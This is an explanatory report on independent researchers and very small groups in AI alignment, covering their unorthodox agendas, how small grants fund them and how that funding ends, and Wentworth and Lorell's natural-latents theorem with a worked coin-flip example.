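# Independent researchers and very small groups in AI alignment, and the unorthodox agendas they sustain

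## What independent alignment research is and which agendas count as unorthodox

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Most of the difficulty comes from these more capable systems, because nobody has a dependable way to check the output of a system that plans better than its checkers. Researchers disagree about whether studying today's language models is a good way to work on this problem. Most funded work is based on the assumption that it is, which a few scattered people think is a mistake.

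Researchers in the field work on agendas, which are connected sets of problems, methods and reasons for thinking that solving the problems would help. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), sorts a year of output into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page groups work into one agenda if it shares methods or aims, or sometimes only leaders and collaborators. Some agendas have a single team and a clear plan, while others are huge and have no leader.

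Most alignment researchers do one of four kinds of work, all of which usually start from existing models. Post-training teams, mostly at AI companies, take a model already trained on a large body of text and adjust it until it gives the answers they want. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for the computations that produce its behaviour. Evaluators test what a model can do and whether it will deceive or disobey. Oversight researchers design ways for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

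### Who is independent

An independent researcher sets her own agenda and lives on grants, savings or donations, with no employer directing the work. A very small group is two to five researchers working on one agenda, whether or not they have founded an organisation. John Wentworth fits both definitions. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant for alignment research about a year later. He now works with David Lorell in a group of two.

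Several kinds of people resemble independent researchers but are not fully independent. An employee of a ten-person institute may have few colleagues, but someone else can change her project. A doctoral student has a supervisor and a thesis to finish, and the thesis can drift far from the reason for starting it. One student in his seventh year, who had hoped to work on alignment, described a thesis project with almost no bearing on it. Fellowship participants are the easiest to miscount. Many are formally self-employed, but programmes such as MATS place mostly junior researchers with an experienced mentor. Wentworth declines to call them fully independent because they do not have to work out for themselves what to do, and he seems right. If counted, they would far outnumber everyone else in the category, since one estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical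 fellowships that year.

Some researchers have an employer but choose their own research. One independent in France took his grants through a non-profit that gave him an employment contract, because self-employed people there have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a brain-like AI safe, is harder to classify. He took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 alongside a full-time job and began looking for grants in 2020, partly because he did not want to move to a city with an alignment organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund, then a main source of such grants, turned him down, but another funder took him on some months later. He now works for the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, from his home in Boston, and still publishes his own yearly research plan. A strict reading of the definition excludes him because he has a salary, but the salary makes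 little difference to what would happen to his agenda if he stopped. It is more accurate to call him self-directed but employed, a description that also fits a tenured professor who picks her own problems.

### Two tests for an unorthodox agenda

The term "independent" describes a researcher's working arrangements, not their ideas. Many very small groups do conventional work. Cadenza Labs, for example, has about three people and builds tests for lie detectors on language models. An agenda should count as unorthodox only if few people work on it and it rejects an assumption behind most funded work, such as the assumption that studying today's language models is the best route to alignment.

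Byrnes's agenda passes both tests. Arb Research estimated that one to five full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers make one) work on it, compared with more than 500 people "in some sense" on post-training. Byrnes also rejects the assumption that the AI most worth worrying about will learn as today's language models do. He expects that it may learn more as a brain does, through a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. He therefore studies the circuits behind human social instincts and asks what reward function could give such a system some concern for people. If he is right, much of what post-training teams know about language models will not apply to it.

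Weak-to-strong generalisation shows that a small headcount is not enough to make an agenda unorthodox. Researchers on this agenda let a weaker model supervise a stronger one, look for training methods that beat the usual human feedback, and then track whether those methods break as models improve. The survey estimates that 2 to 20 full-time equivalents work on it, and the money comes largely from people who fund the AI companies' own research. The agenda is orthodox because it rests entirely on the mainstream assumptions that the relevant systems are descendants of current models and that experiments on current models are informative about them.

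The assumption test is harder to apply, because people disagree about what the mainstream assumes. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, tries to express explanations of a neural network's behaviour as formal objects precise enough to predict rare and extreme outputs better than sampling can. This work is unusual, but in a June 2026 forum reply, someone who evidently does it gave a simple account of how it fits the age of language models: "just apply our methods to LLMs!" It is fair to call the centre half unorthodox, because it rejects the idea that experiments alone are enough but accepts that today's networks are the right thing to study.

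Even the headcount depends heavily on the assumption. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote *PSA* (2026), the post that drew this reply, to correct an acquaintance who believed that much of the AI safety community works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They listed only the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or on their own. A commenter replied that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work. Both sides were describing much the same field, but the commenter included people who make present models more honest or study how their training generalises, on the view that these lessons will last, while Nguyen and Barnett mostly left them out. Nguyen and Barnett also conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative, and said that they were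 not calling the indirect work a mistake.

### Why a field without a paradigm might suit people working alone

Wentworth has given the best-known argument for doing this kind of research outside institutions. He calls alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the right problems, concepts or tests of success. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described optics before Newton as a subject in which each writer had to start again from the foundations. Alignment concerns a technology that does not fully exist and relies on concepts, such as agency, that nobody can yet define well, so Wentworth sees finding the right framing as part of the job, perhaps the main part.

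An employee usually inherits a frame, because senior staff have already decided what the problem is and hired people to work on it. An independent researcher has no such commitment, so she can drop a frame when it stops helping and bring in tools that her colleagues lack (Wentworth draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory). Wentworth adds that it is a very promising sign if existing strategies look wrong to a newcomer for reasons that most readers would not notice.

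He acknowledges that a researcher whose frame nobody shares has to explain it from the ground up, including the intuitions that led her to it, and spend much of her time writing for people who think differently. Without that writing, she gets neither money nor useful criticism. Another independent researcher warned that even clear writing may get no response, because the forums where alignment researchers gather favour particular problems and styles of work.

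A reader with academic sympathies replied that the field should stop being preparadigmatic as soon as it can. He had seen able researchers from another discipline stay away because they could not measure progress in alignment or form an intuition for what works. He proposed working on concrete technical problems and judging the results by ordinary standards, which he thought would attract large numbers of academics. He also thought that people who work alone are slow, because research intuition takes years to build and a good supervisor, even one from another field, shortens the process.

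Wentworth wants a paradigm too, so the dispute is largely about whether researchers should find the right concepts first and measure afterwards, or whether the concepts will come out of work on problems they can already measure. His argument shows that independents are free to try new frames, but not that they find good ones. Byrnes's position at Astera also suggests that independents aren't the only people with that freedom.

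Since Wentworth wrote, around the end of 2021, the field has moved largely in the academic direction. In a classification of every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, 31 papers were on AI safety in 2021, or 0.7 per cent of the total. For 2026 there were 999, or 8.3 per cent, with one of the three conferences still to come. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the counts are approximate, but the rise is far too large to be an artefact. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 concerned interpretability and only 27 concerned agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and abstraction are. Theorists publish much of their work on forums, so these counts overstate the gap. Still, supervision and measurable quality did attract academics, who mostly went to work on language models.

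Whether that counts as success depends on how well lessons from present systems transfer to much stronger ones. One commenter on *PSA* thought theory was in a slump for good reason. Five years earlier, he wrote, people had assumed that human-level AI would require deep insight into intelligence, but companies then got most of the way there with computing power, data, and trial and error. He thought alignment would probably advance the same way. Another replied that trial and error works only if the errors are survivable. If the first failed attempt to align a superintelligence is fatal, theory has to come first, however poor its record without experiments. Others argued from physics, citing general relativity for one side and the early nuclear piles for the other. Those examples settle little, since physicists could have been wrong about either and tried again. The worry about fatal errors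 is a serious reason to keep some theorists at work, but it doesn't help in choosing which theory to back.

### How many people there are

The usual figures for the size of the field come from a September 2025 headcount of about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author listed about 70 technical organisations, estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and described the final numbers as intuitive guesses. AI safety also includes work outside alignment, such as security and defences against misuse.

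Independents are almost entirely missing from the 600. The list has no row for them as a class and none for Wentworth. Only two people have their own rows as one-person efforts, and neither is independent on the strict definition. Astera pays Byrnes's salary, and Roman Yampolskiy is a university professor. Some very small groups do appear. CORAL, the organisation behind a mathematical programme called the learning-theoretic agenda, has two people on the list, and all the active groups under agent foundations have eight in total.

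The 2022 figure, by contrast, did include independents. The same author went through everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, over about six months, and found roughly 80 people outside the listed organisations. That number combines independents, unaffiliated academics and fellowship participants, so independents active on the forum must have been fewer than 80. Including these people also means that the doubling from 300 to 600 does not compare like with like. Without the 80, the organisations of 2022 had about 220 people, and growth to 600 is nearer threefold. Part of that growth reflects better searching, since many of the groups he added for 2025 already existed in 2022.

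There seems to be no published recount for 2026. *Methodology* gives growth of around 20 per cent a year, which would bring the count for the same organisations and newer ones to a little over 700 by autumn 2026. The conference papers suggest that any such figure also misses many academics. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. There is no comparable figure for independents, and the best available number is still the upper bound of 80 from 2022.

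## How small grants pay for research and how the money stops

Independent alignment researchers mostly live on small, short grants, often a few tens of thousands of dollars for six months or a year. From 2017 until August 2026, they usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. The fund collected donations for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and in its last years spent them mostly on AI. Its managers worked part-time, and most also did research or ran organisations in the field.

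### From application to decision

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) describes grant funding at an unusually good time. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and spent about a day on each application. The fund usually answered in about a month and complained that it had too few good projects to support.

Before that single day, an applicant had to read what others had tried, settle on a strategy and defend it in public, all unpaid. Wentworth thought this would take someone with his technical background a few months. He also passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, in which people got grants for alignment research in three ways. A few wrote an application that clearly showed they understood the problem and had a real strategy. Some had a reference from someone the managers already trusted. Others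 had posted work online that showed the same understanding, and Wentworth expected most newcomers to get grants this way. Habryka wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him about their plans.

Applicants needed no doctorate, journal publications or host institution, so the fund could support people an academic funder would have turned away. But a few fund managers made the decisions, so an applicant's chances depended largely on whether they knew the referees and whether any of them could follow an unfamiliar theory.

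In the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one person familiar with the process guessed that fund managers made explicit cost-benefit estimates for only 5 to 20 per cent of grants. A manager often handled similar applications and saw no need to repeat the estimate each time. An agenda with one researcher has few similar applications to compare it with, so decisions about funding it probably depended even more on the manager's own view of the field.

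Wentworth once compared notes with Evan Hubinger, who assessed applications and held very different views about what matters in alignment. Because money was abundant, they expected to mostly agree on which applications deserved funding, even though they would rank them differently. A funder with plenty to spend can back an unorthodox agenda that seems plausible, even if its premise looks probably wrong. When money is short, evaluators have to rank applications, and the result depends much more on who reads them.

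### Payment and renewal

A guest manager at the fund later said that it usually offered people who wanted to try alignment research about six months of support at 70 per cent of what they would have earned in industry, mainly to deter those who only wanted the money. At that rate, a $90,000 grant corresponds to an industry salary of about $129,000. Managers made exceptions. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70 per cent, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount or more. Researchers who did well could get further support, usually still at 70 per cent.

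Paying an individual is also legally awkward for a charity because it must show that the work is charitable. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026, checks this for each individual and then provides a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for people without charitable status. Even so, Habryka warns in Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* that he has found it close to impossible to send money to Russia or India.

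Researchers usually have to apply again to renew a grant. If a decision takes a month, a researcher on a six-month grant has to apply by the end of the fifth month, with five months of results at most. That may be enough for someone running experiments on an existing model, but a theorist who spent those months learning that her first framing was wrong will have little to show.

### One researcher's four years

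*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) gives dates and sums of money, which few people who leave the field publish. rmoehn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. In April 2016 he became a research student at the university there. He experimented with interrupting reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards, and spent much of the year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation.

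From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He began writing software that he hoped would persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, to hire him. He then spent some months helping other people earn money for effective altruist causes. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research non-profit. It did not hire him, but he later improved one of its programs anyway.

rmoehn's only research funding came from Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. It covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn had settled on $5,000 a month, which would come to about $45,000. As a freelancer, he had to pay his own social insurance, take time off to do his accounts, and save for periods without work. During 2019 he built another program, drew up definitions for 23 research projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the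 third time, and started running experiments.

Christiano did not extend the funding. rmoehn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and to a fund run by the EA Foundation, and both rejected him. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects, had accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and picked his proposal for one of the teams. He could not find money to live on from March to May. He announced on 12 March 2020 that he was leaving. Over almost four years, he had received research funding for about a fifth of the time.

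He blamed only himself. He wrote that his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and that he had not built relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. He lived far from where alignment researchers meet and, for family reasons, did not want to move. He knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. He also found the work discouraging, because he could tell when software worked but never whether his research was useful.

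He may have been a poor fit for research, as he half suspected. But he thought his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics. Short funding makes that mistake more likely, because someone without secure money has strong reasons to seek results and a job right away. Byrnes could wait after his own rejection because he still had a full-time job.

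rmoehn did not disappear from the field. He coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp, and his profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now points to projects that "we're sponsoring" through an organisation called Ashgro. He seems to have ended up helping other people receive their grants.

### Who gives, and in what amounts

Small grants are a tiny share of AI safety funding. The table below uses a compilation of funders' figures from summer 2026 and adds the mean grant, which is total dollars divided by the number of grants.

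| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Mean grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | about $1.8M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | – | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | about $393,000 | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | – | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | about $370,000 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | about $26,000 | $6M |
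| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | – | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | – | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | – | $4M |

Many of these entries are estimates. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview is double the growth in a total on its website during the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its figures cover only the grants it makes public.

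The mean also overstates the size of a typical grant. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) calculated the mean and median of AI safety grants made in 2022. Open Philanthropy's mean was about $1.3 million and its median $239,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's mean was $38,000 and its median $19,000. Open Philanthropy's median was therefore about 13 times the Long-Term Future Fund's, and its mean more than 30 times. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, rarely made grants as small as the $40,000 that an individual might need.

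The same commenter suggested that this is because a $10,000 grant to a stranger may take as much administrative work as a $1 million grant to a known organisation, which is also easier to trust. The staff numbers in the 2026 compilation fit this explanation. Coefficient Giving had about 70 people on AI safety, who each moved an average of about $5.7 million through roughly three grants in 2025. Manifund had one person, who moved $6 million through 234 grants. The comparison makes Manifund look more efficient than it is, because outsiders do much of its assessment.

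The funders in the table expected to give about $1.8 billion in total in 2026. Manifund and BlueDot Impact, the two that concentrate on small projects and individuals, together expected to give about $10 million, or roughly 0.6 per cent. Small grants also come from other sources. In July 2026, for example, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai that offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project. Even so, the field's total budget could rise greatly without independent researchers receiving much more money.

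### Regranting and the S-process

Outsiders called regrantors assess applications for Manifund. Each receives a budget and can make grants from it without a committee's approval. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of less than $14,000 each.

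Some of this money went to work that a conventional panel would probably have struggled to judge. Three regrantors gave $80,000 to a team studying acausal interactions, in which agents who cannot affect one another still reason about one another's choices. Thomas Larsen, who gave half of it, wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things. He also gave $40,000 by himself to a project called Synthesizing Standalone World-Models. Two other regrantors gave $21,000 to someone known as thebes for what the listing calls model tinkering.

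These three grants amount to about 7 per cent of the cycle's spending. Forethought, an organisation that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligence, received $365,000 from five regrantors, or about 18 per cent. Regranting therefore lets one enthusiastic regrantor fund an odd idea, but regrantors often prefer established groups too. They also assess quality much as the Long-Term Future Fund did, by asking people they know.

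The S-process is a way for funders who disagree to give money together. A funder who waits may find that someone else has paid for a project, which leaves more money for causes that only the first funder likes. If every funder waits, good projects go unfunded. Andrew Critch and others developed the S-process for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype. Lightcone Commons also uses the S-process.

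*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a system in which each funder ranks projects by where the next dollar would do the most good, and the ranking changes as projects receive money. A funder might give only to one project until a second becomes an equally good use of the next dollar, then fund both until a third does. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi, one of the first evaluators, calls each of these rankings a curve. Evaluators produce curves for projects, and a funder who does not want to study the applications can rank the evaluators instead.

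When two funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has a budget of $6 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $2 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, paying $75,000 and $25,000. The second funder then covers the remaining $50,000 alone. Each pays $75,000 in total, and neither gains anything by waiting for the other to pay first.

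Nobody can veto a grant on Lightcone Commons, which helps unorthodox agendas. A project that one evaluator loves and six think worthless can still get money if some funder trusts that evaluator, whereas a panel that averaged scores would reject it. But the fees work against such agendas. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, so recommending a $90,000 grant brings in $1,800 and recommending a $1 million grant brings in $20,000, even though an obscure theory can take longer to assess than a well-known institute.

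The process is also slow. Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* gives an April deadline for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and the fund planned to announce the results in the autumn. The round had six recommenders on its main track and three on each of two smaller ones. To compensate for the delay, both funders that use the process have added a form of regranting. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, chosen people make speculation grants before the main round, and an applicant needs one to be sure of consideration. These grantors sometimes give an organisation more than the full process later recommends. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $0.59 million in such excess payments.

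Lightcone Commons has direct grantors, who can pay a project immediately. If a direct grantor gives $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. The grantor in effect insures the researcher against a bad result, and loses the money only if the evaluators disagree with the grant.

### Collapse, shortage and closure

The abundance that Wentworth described came partly from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to AI safety until the company went bankrupt in November 2022. According to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, FTX had lots of money and a low bar for grants, so many projects started and many people decided to enter the field. The commenter added that after the collapse, some grantees never received money FTX had promised, some organisations were afraid to spend what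 they had received in case the bankruptcy process took it back, and other funders covered part of the loss.

The people whom FTX had attracted were still there in 2023, and they applied elsewhere. Habryka reported more than 600 applications to Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme he helped to run, and said his team would not be able to evaluate many of them properly. The main post, from July, reported that grantmakers said they now had more promising applicants than money, the reverse of the previous few years. A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that it could use more money. The post advised applicants to consider asking for less and warned that grants for training newcomers now made much less sense to funders.

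Commenters disagreed about whether money was the constraint. One had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they lacked qualified people to assess grants. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX failed and said that there was less money around. Both were probably right about part of the system, since a shortage of assessors hurts small applicants even when the money exists. The Long-Term Future Fund was less of an alternative to Open Philanthropy than it looked, as commenters estimated that between 40 per cent and two-thirds of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

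The fund recovered enough to continue for three more years. In late 2024, one of its managers argued that it was often the only place where an early-stage technical researcher outside the big institutions could apply, because most large funders would not consider requests below a few hundred thousand dollars. He recalled serious talk in January 2022 of closing the fund and letting others take over, and said that many of the proposed replacements had never appeared. He was raising money when he wrote this, but the point about replacements was documented.

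The LTFF closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little under $43,000 each. Caleb Parikh, who had led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that he and the other managers had decided to step back, though this time the money had not run out. One reason he gave was that other funders now ran large programmes for technical safety research and career changes. He also doubted that assessing grants full-time gives a person deep views about the field, and the managers had other work that seemed more useful.

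Parikh's remaining reason concerns independent researchers most directly. The grants that excited him often created the most legal risk for the charity, and he listed among them grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he came to adjust what he would consider. He called this a reasonable position for a charity, but it still put researchers at a disadvantage for working alone, whatever the managers thought of their ideas.

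The managers kept $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the remaining balance, for existing applicants and the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor within the same charity that opened on 11 August, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The new fund described its seed grant as roughly $1 million and hoped to raise much more. A grant of $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work, by the estimate that the Long-Term Future Fund's manager used in 2024.

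Individuals can apply to the new fund, but its staff mainly want to make it easier to found organisations. They argue that the field lacks organisations, and that only those that hire people can absorb the large sums they expect from newly rich AI company employees. The fund would still suit researchers who work alone in some ways, since most grants should be below $150,000 and the staff expect many of them to fail.

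Donors who relied on outside advice also lost their usual way of giving. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and that both were closing. It approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation in 2026, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It will not evaluate the Transformative AI Fund until early 2027, when that fund should have a track record. The new fund has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026.

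Lightcone Commons took over part of the old fund's work. It imported almost all pending applications from people who had agreed to share them, so many applicants did not have to reapply. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations announced by 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were settled and had published a report on the round.

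The new timetable suits independent researchers less well than the old one. Rounds come every three months and applications close two months before the results, so a researcher who just misses a deadline waits five months for a decision. Someone on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one within weeks of starting. Direct grantors can cover the gap for researchers who know them.

The funders' names have changed more than the people behind them. Parikh and Habryka both managed the old fund and are now evaluators on Lightcone Commons. Tallinn's $10 million and Moskovitz's $5 million made up about three-fifths of the total on the tentative list for the first round. Tallinn is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving. One commenter on the closure expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of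 the people choosing them, and thought this was inevitable in such a small field.

### What renewal does to the odds

Short grants can add up to a serious risk of losing funding, because each renewal may fail. Suppose a researcher has won her first grant and wants to work for three years, and each renewal has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. On six-month grants she needs five renewals, so her chance of lasting the three years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. On yearly grants she needs two, and her chance is 0.8², or 64 per cent.

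Funders might be more cautious about renewing for a full year, but the yearly chance of renewal would have to fall to about 57 per cent before the researcher was no better off than on six-month grants. To have even odds of finishing on six-month grants, she would need a renewal chance of about 87 per cent each time. The calculation leaves out the benefit of short grants to funders, who can stop early when the work is poor. Studies of grant length in other sciences help to weigh that benefit against the researcher's lower chance of finishing.

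A second funder helps a great deal. If one funds a researcher half the time when the first says no, her chance of renewal rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and her chance of lasting three years on six-month grants rises from 33 to 59 per cent. Byrnes was lucky enough to find another funder after his first rejection, but rmoehn, who had two funds to try, was not.

The same reasoning applies to whole agendas. A carrier is a person without whom an agenda would have little or no active work. Suppose an agenda has three carriers, all on six-month grants with an 80 per cent chance of renewal. Each stops within three years with probability 67 per cent. If they have separate funders who decide independently, the probability that all three stop is 0.67³, or about 30 per cent. If they share one funder, their outcomes are correlated. In the extreme case where the funder renews all of them or none, the probability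 that all three stop is 67 per cent, the same as for one person. With yearly grants, the two probabilities fall to about 5 per cent and 36 per cent.

Real funders fall somewhere between these cases. They have separate budgets but share evaluators, ask the same people for references and, in some cases, draw on the same fortunes. Separate fortunes may also be linked. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, and Shapira describes Tallinn as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One respondent quoted an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher.

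Suppose a crash has a 10 per cent chance of happening during the three years and would end all three grants. The risk to the agenda with separate funders then rises from 30 to about 37 per cent. Under yearly grants it rises from about 5 to 14 per cent, a larger relative increase. Another reply to Chen suggested that losing the funding this way may be fine, since money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That could be true for the field as a whole, but an agenda that depended on three people would still have lost all of them.

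## Natural abstractions, a theory of shared concepts developed by two researchers

John Wentworth has worked on natural abstractions since about 2020, in recent years with David Lorell. The agenda starts from the hypothesis that very different minds observing the same world will learn many of the same concepts, because only a few summaries of a complicated system help predict anything else. For example, a person and an AI studying a gas should both end up with something like temperature. If the hypothesis is true, people have a better chance of finding their own concepts inside an AI and using them to specify what it should do.

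### Whether two minds can share a concept

An AI that predicts the world well might not use the same concepts as people do. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. An AI could therefore predict every photograph of a forest without any internal quantity that corresponds to a tree, and an engineer who wanted it to protect trees would have no such quantity to use in specifying that goal.

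In practice, different minds form matching concepts surprisingly often. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning from all the logically possible ones, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks. Examples like these cannot show when a match is guaranteed, which is what Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know.

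Wentworth wants the guarantee for a particular plan. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he proposes understanding abstraction and agency well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, then looking among them for a good goal. Engineers would then redirect the AI's general problem-solving machinery towards that goal, which he calls retargeting the search. He describes this as a median plan among many, and works on abstraction because he thinks most other plausible plans get stuck there too.

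### Natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once an observer knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, or the reverse.
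- **Redundancy:** an observer can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in either of two regions of the gas. The molecules also collide so chaotically that, for someone who knows the temperature, the exact motions in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

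Other descriptions of the gas meet only one condition. The complete state of the first region satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who knows it has nothing left to learn about that region, but nobody could recover it from the second region. Someone could easily tell from either region whether the gas is above 20°C, but that fact leaves out most of what they could learn about one region by putting a thermometer in the other.

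Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent given that shared value.

### The theorem and what it means for two minds

The central theorem is that if L is redundant and M mediates, then M determines L, even when L and M come from different models. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but a short calculation gives the same result.

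The calculation uses two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The conditional entropy H(L | M) is the average uncertainty about L that remains after learning M, and is zero exactly when M determines L. The conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | M) is how much X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other to someone who knows M, and is zero exactly when M mediates.

Because L is redundant, L = f(X₁) and L = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. The uncertainty in a variable equals the information it shares with itself, so:

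H(L | M) = I(L; L | M) = I(f(X₁); g(X₂) | M)

Applying a function to data can lose information but never add any, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) share no more than X₁ and X₂ do:

I(f(X₁); g(X₂) | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) = 0

Since entropy cannot be negative, H(L | M) = 0, and M determines L.

Suppose Alice and Bob have learned different models of the same data. They make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the two variables. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, because Alice's is redundant and Bob's mediates. Anyone who could read Bob's latent could in principle calculate Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, the theorem applies in both directions, and the two latents contain the same information.

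Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, and he could use X₁ or X₂, since both mediate. Her latent is certain to be a function of his only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

When the theorem is applied to alignment, Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. The condition on the AI is fairly weak, since its latents need only explain the observations fully. The condition on the human concept is stronger, because the concept must be recoverable from each observation. Much of what people care about, such as whether a patient is in pain, is hard to recover with near certainty from ordinary sensors.

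The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people and AIs would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They assume that both sides divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and make identical predictions about them. Two separately trained models will rarely agree exactly, and the theorem's allowance for error does not cover their disagreement.

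### Two thousand flips of a coin

Real observations rarely meet the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure each failure in bits. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | M), and the redundancy errors are H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂). The theorem then becomes:

H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂)

This follows in two steps, both of which assume that M is known. First, the uncertainty in L is at most the information L shares with X₁, plus the uncertainty about L that remains once X₁ is known. Second, the information L shares with X₁ is at most the information X₂ shares with X₁, plus the uncertainty about L that remains once X₂ is known. So if X₁ and X₂ share little information given M, and each of them almost determines L, then M almost determines L too.

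In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let M be the bias and L the side that came up more often in the first batch. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines L exactly, so the redundancy error for that batch is also zero.

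The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, both batches will almost certainly contain more heads than tails. Their majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is within a few percentage points of 50 per cent. Averaged over all biases, they differ about 1.8 per cent of the time, and knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L.

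The inequality therefore gives H(L | M) ≤ 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula uses the larger redundancy error twice, which gives about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the tighter bound is fairly close.
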